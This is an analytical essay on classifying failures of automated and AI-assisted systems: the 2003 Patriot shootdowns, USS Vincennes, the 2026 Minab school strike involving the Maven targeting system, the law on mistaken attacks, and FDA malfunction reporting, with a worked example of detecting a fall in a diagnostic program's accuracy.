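Several accounts of the Tornado shootdown became public on 14 May 2004. US Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the region, announced that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and it attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and listed the wide classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the transponder. The Register (2004) reported that Caplin had admitted a "system error".

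These descriptions mostly agree on the facts. The crew's decision was probably reasonable given the information they had. The transponder malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The computer's classification was wrong, but the track met the programmed criteria, so the computer worked as specified. Using worldwide criteria in a war against one country was a design choice, and the Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter.

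Each description led to different repairs. On the British side, the failed transponder led the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry to recommend that the Tornado's cockpit warning work in every failure mode and that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off. A warning would help only if the crew knew what to do next, and the Board found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

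The classification error called for narrower criteria, although a battery using them might fail to recognise an unfamiliar missile aimed at it. McCarthy argues that headquarters could have sent new criteria by radio for the crew to enter by hand, but the RAF had no control over an American weapon. The published summary lists five of the Board's 12 recommendations, and none of the five is to change the criteria. The Board wanted the American investigators to receive its full report and British liaison officers to follow up on the investigators' actions.

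If the crew's decision was reasonable, there was nobody to discipline, but the rules and training that made it reasonable still needed attention. The Board listed both as contributory factors. The rules were not strong enough to prevent a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence, and the training had not adequately covered false alarms.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. In automatic mode, a Patriot unit fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that commanders left the units in that mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with the Patriot since the 1970s and later led the Army's study of human factors in the shootdowns.

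On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the units were in automatic mode, so the order was in effect an order to fire. The interceptor's seeker, which switches on near the target, found no missile and homed in on an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns.

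Central Command's summary of its investigation gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary also found, without giving details, that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status.

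According to Central Command, people misidentified a real aircraft, while according to Hawley, the equipment produced a track that matched no real object. Hawley's account is later and personal, but it explains more. The Washington Post noted that the official summary gave no explanation of how operators could confuse a plane's radar profile with that of a faster missile. On either account, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software may make the same error at the same time.

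An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he did not abort the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually said no disciplinary action was warranted. The officer's order can be called user error, because he either did not know or had forgotten that the units were in automatic mode. But the standby procedure, introduced less than two weeks earlier in response to the first shootdown, contributed to the second by turning an order to prepare into an order to fire.

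The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then imposed a much blunter fix. It barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that authorisation, so Hawley thinks the order removed the Patriot from combat. The units did not fire again, and luckily there were no more missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

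### Automation for a heavier attack

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. But the committee also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. In one of these incidents, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

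One shortfall was the very poor performance of Mode 4, which had also done badly in many training exercises. The committee was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Another was that air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was that the Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators learned to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days in which Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

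This ratio affects how much a missing IFF reply should count as evidence that a track is hostile. If friendly transponders had failed to answer on only one flight in 100, there would have been about 410 silent friendly flights and nine enemy missiles. A silent track would then have been about 45 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile, before considering its speed or path. Only a very distinctive flight profile could outweigh those odds, and the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad.

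The error rate also depends on the denominator. The committee estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so two wrong engagements is a tiny error rate by that measure. But Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or nearly one in five. The same system could therefore meet a limit on errors per observation and fail a limit on errors per engagement.

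Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Hawley's early studies suggested that the Patriot's rules were too "brittle" for automatic use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The Army became much more confident in the mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the Army's reliance on it, and a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

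In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) looks for causes even earlier, in how armed forces buy software. He argues that accidents become more likely if operators can give feedback only in the final tests, when it is too late to change the basic design. He accepts that human error contributes to military accidents, but argues that the way these systems were developed "set end-users up to fail". Hawley makes a similar complaint about military procurement.

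The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. The Army added oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications, but it did not make training much longer. According to Hawley, similar incidents still occurred in tests of later software. He doubts that supervision can be made reliable, because people are poor at watching a system for hours and then stepping in within a minute. More control may therefore achieve little if operators lack the experience to use it. Hawley doesn't reject automation, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot.

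### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The Patriot crews received wrong information from their equipment, whereas the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes misread correct information in 1988. On 3 July that year, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers, had recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

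Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data under stress. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators. The Pentagon then largely cleared them too. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain and crew had acted under severe stress. A memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the Secretary of Defense ordered an administrative censure withdrawn. The United States also said it would offer compensation to the victims' families, so payment did not depend on finding the crew or the equipment at fault.

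The design of the displays got some attention even though both the equipment and the crew were cleared. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, officers had to compare successive altitude readings, which is easy to get wrong in a gunfight. Crowe's endorsement of the inquiry called for more work on how the Aegis displays presented vital information. The Navy later funded research on tactical decisions under stress, including tests of new displays. The finding that the system "worked as designed" therefore applied to its data, and the Navy still questioned the design.

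The command climate, the expectations and pressures that commanders create, received less scrutiny. Stress helps explain why sailors misread a screen, but not why the ship was in the gunfight, and Crowe did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Expectations probably mattered too. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that analysts had no intelligence that Iran had armed its F-14s to attack ships or ground targets, but thought it possible. A crew aware of that possibility had more reason to treat a supposed F-14 as a threat.

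### Separate investigations and one definition of failure

US forces often investigate an accident twice. The safety investigation is like a no-blame investigation in civil aviation, except that the military keeps much of the report private. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use that testimony to punish anyone. A separate legal or command investigation gathers evidence for discipline, compensation claims and public release, and may consider whether someone acted on an honest mistake of fact.

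The British summary of the Tornado inquiry mentions a US Board of Officers and a US Safety Board. Earlier, in 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. According to GAO (1997), the auditing office of Congress, an accident investigation board examined the shootdown, and inquiries under military criminal law followed.

The separation encourages witnesses to be frank, but the public mostly learns only the answer to the legal question. Central Command's finding of no negligence concerns whether the Patriot crew deserved punishment, not whether the criteria were too broad. The Defense Science Board addressed causes, but its full report is classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release even a summary of the F/A-18 investigation.

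The Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* uses a broader term, "failure", that covers both mistakes and malfunctions. It defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, lists human error, malfunctions, problems between people and machines, lost communications, coding errors, enemy action and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes. The 2023 version repeats this list, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

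The definition would easily cover the F/A-18 shootdown, whether one blames the false track or the misunderstood order. The Tornado shootdown is harder because the computer applied its criteria as designed, though nobody intended it to classify a friendly jet as a missile. The words "intended or designed" leave some doubt about which should count. But the directive also aims to prevent unintended engagements, in which force harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target, and both shootdowns fit that description. An investigator using these terms could record a failure without first deciding whether the crew or the equipment was at fault, but would still have to decide what to repair.

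The 2023 version appears to still be in force as of early December 2026, although a revision is due. In June, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that a White House memorandum on the subject gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. It suggests clearer definitions of autonomy and of the groups of targets a weapon may attack, but does not discuss the definition of failure.

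## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike came at about 10:45 a.m., according to a provincial governor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once belonged to the base.

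Sources disagree on the death toll. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, counted 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* reports 156 deaths, including more than 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died.

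People suspected AI almost at once. The US military was choosing targets with the help of an AI-enabled system called Maven, which uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of the model.

### How an outdated record became a target

Palantir's Maven Smart System is planning software and does not fire weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a line of attack and munitions. Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, while Claude scans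 and summarises documents.

The error began in the records of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets. People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the agency's data still labelled the school building as a military target. Satellite images, however, showed that the building had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016 and had since gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

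A fixed site like the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance. Albergotti's sources thought it had probably been on a target list that the United States compiled over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers review it. The sources said a site identified as a school would have come off the list. But a lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard has little reason to object.

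According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, Maven then included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. People would normally review each target again in the last day or two before an attack. If something seemed odd, they could ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Central Command officers drew up the coordinates from the outdated data.

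These checks were less independent than they look. The lawyers, Maven and the final reviewers may all have relied on the same DIA label, so their agreement added little assurance. Two Patriot batteries with the same radar could share an error in the same way in 2003. Only someone who re-examined the site or searched for it online would have had a good chance of finding the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

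Maven's recommendation was a wrong output, but it is hard to call it a malfunction. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites figures from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. However, nothing in the accounts of the strike suggests that a model mistook the playground for a barracks. If Maven was meant to rank sites that military records listed as enemy facilities, it worked as intended. Its recommendation was reasonable if the available information was only the DIA's label, but not if it included what a web search would have turned up.

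### From human error to overtrust

On 11 March, the Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame for the targeting. Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and that a human error of a kind common in wartime was more likely. They stressed that the findings were preliminary and that nobody yet knew why outdated data had gone unchecked. The same day, two sources told Reuters that the targeting data appeared to be out of date (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*).

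There was a good precedent for this view that did not involve AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA, using old maps, mistook the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

A week after the Times report, Albergotti went further, citing sources, including former military officials, who blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it could have studied the satellite images more closely or searched the internet. This is plausible for a system told to look for signs of civilian use, but it is weaker as a defence of Maven, because what software could have found doesn't show what Maven did.

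In September, Bloomberg published a less favourable account of Maven, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven had recommended the site and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. These sources had months more evidence to draw on than the officials who spoke in March, so their account probably deserves more weight, although they are also anonymous and the review is unpublished. The two accounts are compatible, since in both the record was wrong and people approved the strike. In the later account, those people also erred by treating Maven's recommendation as a reason for confidence when it may only have repeated the DIA's label.

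The Pentagon has said much less in public. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the school strike "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited CNN's finding that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review.

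In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The US Navy's 1988 inquiry into the USS Vincennes came to much the same conclusion about that ship's computers. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, which is consistent with Cooper's statement in March that people always decide what to strike.

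### The database, the missing specialists and the speed

"Human error" doesn't explain why the record stayed wrong for about a decade, even if somebody forgot to update it or failed to check it. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. The DIA was also late in moving from an old database, MIDB, to its replacement, MARS. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had written a note identifying the site as a school, and the military missed it. If the note existed, "outdated intelligence" is slightly misleading, because somebody in the system had the right answer but it never reached the record that planners and Maven relied on.

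Calling the strike a malfunction of Maven would not explain the database any better, and would draw attention away from a decision about staff. Bloomberg reported that the military's civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. An analysis in Lawfare had already urged investigators to consider whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's dismantling of the structures that protect civilians had helped make the attack possible. The specialists might still have missed the school, but its entrances and playground were visible from above, and their job was to look for signs of civilian life around targets.

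The speed of the campaign also mattered. In March, Cooper said that AI tools turned work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, into seconds (Harding 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut the time to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

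Speed is a weak excuse for the strike, because the school was not a moving target and planners had years to check it. A ten-minute search for each of 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. The Times reported that the DIA and its sister agency for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's combat commands. Planners prepare more targets than they strike, and ten minutes may not always be enough, so the actual workload would be higher, but it still looks manageable. Faster software could have freed the time for such checks, but somebody would have had to decide to use it that way.

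Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error. If one record in 1,000 were wrong in the way the Minab record was, a campaign of this scale, against 13,000 targets, would be expected to hit about 13 such sites. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

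### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, The Yeshiva World reported. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information to the process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

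These repairs fit poorly with the view that technology was not the cause. If a careless analyst had been the only problem, the natural response would have been retraining or discipline. Central Command instead gave Maven an ability it had lacked, which is how engineers treat a functional insufficiency.

Even with the changes, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong record it flags may keep appearing until the responsible agency fixes it. The reported changes do not include bringing back civilian-harm specialists. If staff trusted Maven too much when it checked little, they may trust it more now that it checks for schools, and could easily come to treat a target without a warning flag as verified.

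### How two incident databases filed the strike

Two public databases that collect reports of harm involving AI had to classify the strike before the facts were clear. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, gave its entry, *Incident 1492*, a cautious title beginning with "Purportedly". The entry's classification, which software assigned, is less cautious. It places the strike in the category "lack of capability or robustness", under AI system failures, and lists the AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional.

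This is close to calling the strike a malfunction. But the entry is based on only two news reports, and one of them, from The Guardian, ran under a headline that AI got the blame when the truth was "far more worrying". The same classification scheme has a human-computer interaction category, which would better fit Bloomberg's account of overtrust. No category for the cause of an AI failure would cover a database that people neglected for years.

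The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports and automatically classifies actual harm as an "incident" and potential harm as a "hazard". Its several entries on Minab are inconsistent. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) classifies the strike as an incident on the grounds that the AI sped up and informed decisions that people made. It lists the system's task as recognition or object detection, which does not match the press accounts of an old database label.

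The summary of another entry, the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, attributes the deaths of 165 to 180 civilians to a targeting error caused by an AI system, reportedly Claude. The monitor nevertheless classifies the entry as a hazard, with the explanation that no direct harm has occurred. The monitor had grouped the strike with an Italian article about Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon, and the explanation it gives for that article is identical, word for word. The monitor's own output was therefore wrong, and anyone who counts AI incidents by severity would miss more than 150 deaths in that entry.

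The difference between the databases matters most to people who use them for statistics. A researcher counting AI failures would include Minab if she used the AI Incident Database, but if she used the OECD monitor, her decision would depend on which entry she opened. Neither database can show what Maven did, because that requires the recommendation itself, the records behind it and a log of who looked at them.

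### When a mistake excuses an attack

The law of armed conflict allows forces to attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian buildings. When attackers get the facts wrong, courts judge them on what they knew at the time. The best-known case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who destroyed much of northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction because, given how the situation appeared to him, he could honestly have judged it necessary.

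Whether a mistake must be reasonable as well as honest depends on the accusation. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excuses a person only if it removes the state of mind that the crime requires. If the crime requires an intention to attack civilians, an officer who sincerely believed that the school was a barracks did not have that intention, even if the belief was careless. If recklessness is enough, the officer has a defence only if he was unaware of a serious risk that the building was civilian. An officer who knew that the record was ten years old, suspected that it might be wrong and went ahead anyway would probably not have that defence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but many lawyers read the Rome Statute as requiring more.

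Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts that it must take feasible precautions. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* notes that commanders who attack from a distance usually rely on intelligence services but must still assess how reliable the information is. An honest mistake can therefore protect an officer from a murder charge even when the state has broken its duty to verify.

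The law treats a technical malfunction differently from a mistake, because a malfunction can happen without anyone believing anything false. If a missile aimed correctly at the naval base had lost its guidance and hit the school, nobody would have directed an attack at the school. The dispute would be over whether the attackers had chosen a suitable weapon, maintained it and allowed for the chance of failure. In exceptional cases a state could plead force majeure, meaning that an event beyond its control made it impossible to comply, unless its own conduct had helped cause the event.

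Evidence about the weapon can distinguish a malfunction from a mistake. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) recommended that an inquiry establish the exact munition, its fuse setting and what the mission records and video show. The published evidence suggests that the school was not hit by a stray missile. Amnesty found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, and the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The missiles worked, but the attackers were wrong about what the building was.

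Whether Maven's misidentification could count as the state's mistake depends on what the officers who approved the strike believed, because a mistake of fact is a false belief. States answer for what their armed forces do, so the strike is readily attributable to the United States. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on Maven, considering how often its recommendations had been wrong, whether the officers knew which records it used, and whether they could have checked them. If Maven merely repeated the DIA's label, counting its recommendation as a second piece of evidence would have been an error of reasoning, however good the software was.

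A weapon that selected its own targets would be a harder case. If it misclassified a school bus as an army truck, there might be no person who held a false belief about the bus. The state could call this a malfunction, but the weapon might have performed as well as it did in testing, with an error rate that commanders had accepted. The state could also treat the misclassification as the state's own mistake and argue that the mistake was reasonable. Some legal scholars have proposed treating the most autonomous weapons like organs of the state, so that the state would answer for their actions as it does for its soldiers' actions.

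The state is responsible for the decision to use the weapon whether the wrong output is called a mistake or a malfunction. It is less clear whether a reasonable mistake means that the state broke no rule. The UN International Law Commission's standard list of circumstances that excuse a state includes force majeure but not mistake. A state relying on a mistake therefore has to argue that the rule against attacking civilian buildings covers only buildings that the attackers knew, or should have known, were civilian.

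### The UN mission's finding of a possible war crime

In September 2026, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that at Minab the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that causes civilian deaths or damage. EconoTimes quotes the mission on a different crime, making a civilian object the object of an attack. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly.

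Anzalone's article opens with the easily misread statement that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. The mission found that US forces meant to hit that building and were reckless about whether it was a school, but it did not find that they knew children were inside.

Both the mission and the anonymous American officials who spoke in March pointed to outdated intelligence that nobody had properly checked. The officials called this human error, and the mission called it recklessness, which is also a human failing but not an excuse. The mission's finding is not legally binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court would require. The White House and the State Department rejected the finding, mainly by attacking the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev,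 2026) reported that the mission had written to Washington three times without an answer.

Lawyers disagree about how far the known facts support the charge. *Minab revisited* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, argued that the strike might not meet the Rome Statute's standard of wilfulness, although it was much worse than an unremarkable mistake. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepted that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argued that this failure was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that the planners would struggle to deny having at least accepted the risk. The answer probably depends on who saw the analyst's note. If the people who approved the strike had seen it, a defence of honest mistake would be very difficult, but if it never left a database they didn't use, recklessness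 would be harder to prove against any one of them.

The blog post suggested a more practical route through Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which covers neglect of duty. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a person had a duty to check the target and culpably failed to, not that anyone meant to hit a school. This would suit a case in which one officer skipped a required check, but it would do little about a system in which each person reasonably assumed that somebody else had checked.

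Writing in Lawfare, law professor Crootof (2026) expected the United States to eventually call the Minab strike a "tragic accident" or something similar. The United States had called a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident", and a 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians a "tragic mistake". By late November 2026, the Pentagon had not published even a statement of this kind about Minab.

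## Medical devices: when a missed diagnosis counts as a malfunction

A company that sells a scan-reading program in the United States usually has 30 days after learning of a missed tumour to decide whether to report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such programs as medical devices. The decision can depend on whether the miss was a malfunction.

### The American definition

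The Code of Federal Regulations defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended" (21 CFR 803.3, *How does FDA define the terms used in this part?*). Performance specifications include every claim in the labelling, so a maker that advertises a success rate cannot rely on a lower rate in its own files. Intended performance refers to the use for which the maker labels or markets the device.

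A maker must report any event in which its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to either. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), the agency's guidance on these rules, tells makers to presume that a malfunction will recur, so they have to judge only how dangerous a repeat would be. Makers have 30 calendar days to report, or 5 working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

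The FDA defines user error, or "use error", separately as a device-related "error or mistake made by the person using the device". It uses "mistake" for people and "malfunction" for devices, and has no term for a mistake by the device itself. The closest terms are "failure" and "improper or inadequate design", which the regulation lists alongside malfunction and user error as ways a device can contribute to harm.

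If a user error contributes to a death or serious injury, the maker must report it like any other harmful event. The FDA wants these reports because such errors often reflect problems with the labelling, the user interface or another part of the design. If user error was the only cause and nobody died or suffered serious injury, the maker can keep the details in its complaint files without reporting them. This exception is narrower than its counterpart in aviation, which can cover even dangerous events, but it still lets the maker decide whether a near miss was the user's fault.

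### One missed cancer

Suppose the FDA cleared a program on evidence that it finds 90 of every 100 cancers, and the labelling gives that figure. The program then marks a scan as normal when the patient has a tumour.

If the radiologist also misses the tumour, and the patient starts treatment a year late with a cancer that has spread, the maker probably has to report the event, whether or not it calls the miss a malfunction. Under the FDA's guidance, a device that works properly can still contribute to a serious injury, and a diagnostic device can do so indirectly. Complications that the maker anticipated are not exempt, even if the labelling warns of them, so a published miss rate does not excuse the maker from reporting serious harm to a patient.

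The maker need not report, however, if a qualified person, such as a physician or biomedical engineer, can reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute. That conclusion might be reasonable if the radiologist had signed off the scan as normal before opening the program's result. It would be harder to defend if the program had put the patient at the bottom of the reading list.

Now suppose the radiologist spots the tumour the same afternoon and the patient comes to no harm. The event is then reportable only if it counts as a malfunction, and the definition is unclear on whether it does. The maker can argue that one miss is consistent with a 90 percent success rate, so the program met its specification. Someone who wanted the event reported could cite the words "otherwise perform as intended", since the hospital bought the program to find tumours and it missed one.

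The maker's reading is more natural for a single miss, since the FDA could learn little from individual reports of misses that the labelling allows. But it would also exclude reports of a device repeatedly missing the same kind of finding, such as the obvious tumour at the top of the lung.

Regulators have published one worked example close to this case. It appears in IMDRF (2026), a guide from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum that shows how to code reports so that countries can compare them. In the example, a program fails to flag pneumonia on the chest X-ray of a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. Investigators find that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The program had learned to treat certain cloudy patterns, common in people with this lung disease, as normal variation. The problem appeared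 only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

The guide codes the event as a "false negative result" and attributes it to the program's training and validation. It gives no specification or error rate, so the coders evidently needed neither. An engineer would call this a functional insufficiency.

Another example in the guide, in which an examination confirms that breast implants ruptured and the conclusion is "known inherent risk of device", suggests a different way to code a missed tumour. A maker with a published miss rate might prefer that code to one that attributes the miss to its training data. Both could be accurate, but a reader who saw "known inherent risk" would have little reason to look for a blind spot, while a reader who saw "training/validation" would know which part of the development process to examine. FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse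 Event Report* allows makers that file electronically to use these international codes.

### Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent

A drop in the program's overall success rate is easier to classify than a single miss, though it is hard to notice. If the labelling lists a 90 percent success rate and the program now finds only 80 percent of cases, it fails to meet its performance specifications, which is a malfunction by definition.

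Suppose a hospital checks the program's results on 50 patients with confirmed cancer. It should expect about 5 misses at the promised rate and about 10 at the reduced rate. Either number can vary by chance, so the hospital needs to decide how many misses will lead it to report a problem. If it sets that threshold too low, it will often report a problem with a program that is working as promised.

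Let *n* be the number of cancers and *p* the chance that the program misses any one of them. If the misses are independent, the probability of exactly *k* misses is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* patients from *n*. For exactly 10 misses among 50 cancers at the promised rate, C(50, 10) is about 10.27 billion. Multiplying that by 0.1^10 and 0.9^40 gives 0.015, or 1.5 percent. Adding the probabilities of 11 misses, 12 misses and so on brings the total for "10 or more" to 2.5 percent.

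That is the false alarm rate for a threshold of 10. A threshold of 9 gives 5.8 percent, so 10 is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate below the conventional 5 percent. Repeating the sum with *p* = 0.2 gives the chance of detecting a program that has fallen to 80 percent.

| Confirmed cancers | Misses that raise the alarm | False alarm if the program still finds 90% | Alarm if it has slipped to 80% |
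|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 or more | 12.2% | 81.0% |
| 50 | 9 or more | 5.8% | 69.3% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 2.5% | 55.6% |
| 200 | 28 or more | 4.3% | 98.9% |

When the program misses twice as many cancers as it should, the hospital catches the drop about 56 percent of the time with 50 cancers and a threshold of 10 misses, and about 99 percent of the time with 200 cancers and a threshold of 28. The larger sample helps because the expected numbers of misses before and after the drop are further apart relative to their random variation. With 200 cancers, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, with standard deviations of about 4 and 6. With 50 cancers, they are 5 and 10, with standard deviations of about 2 and 3.

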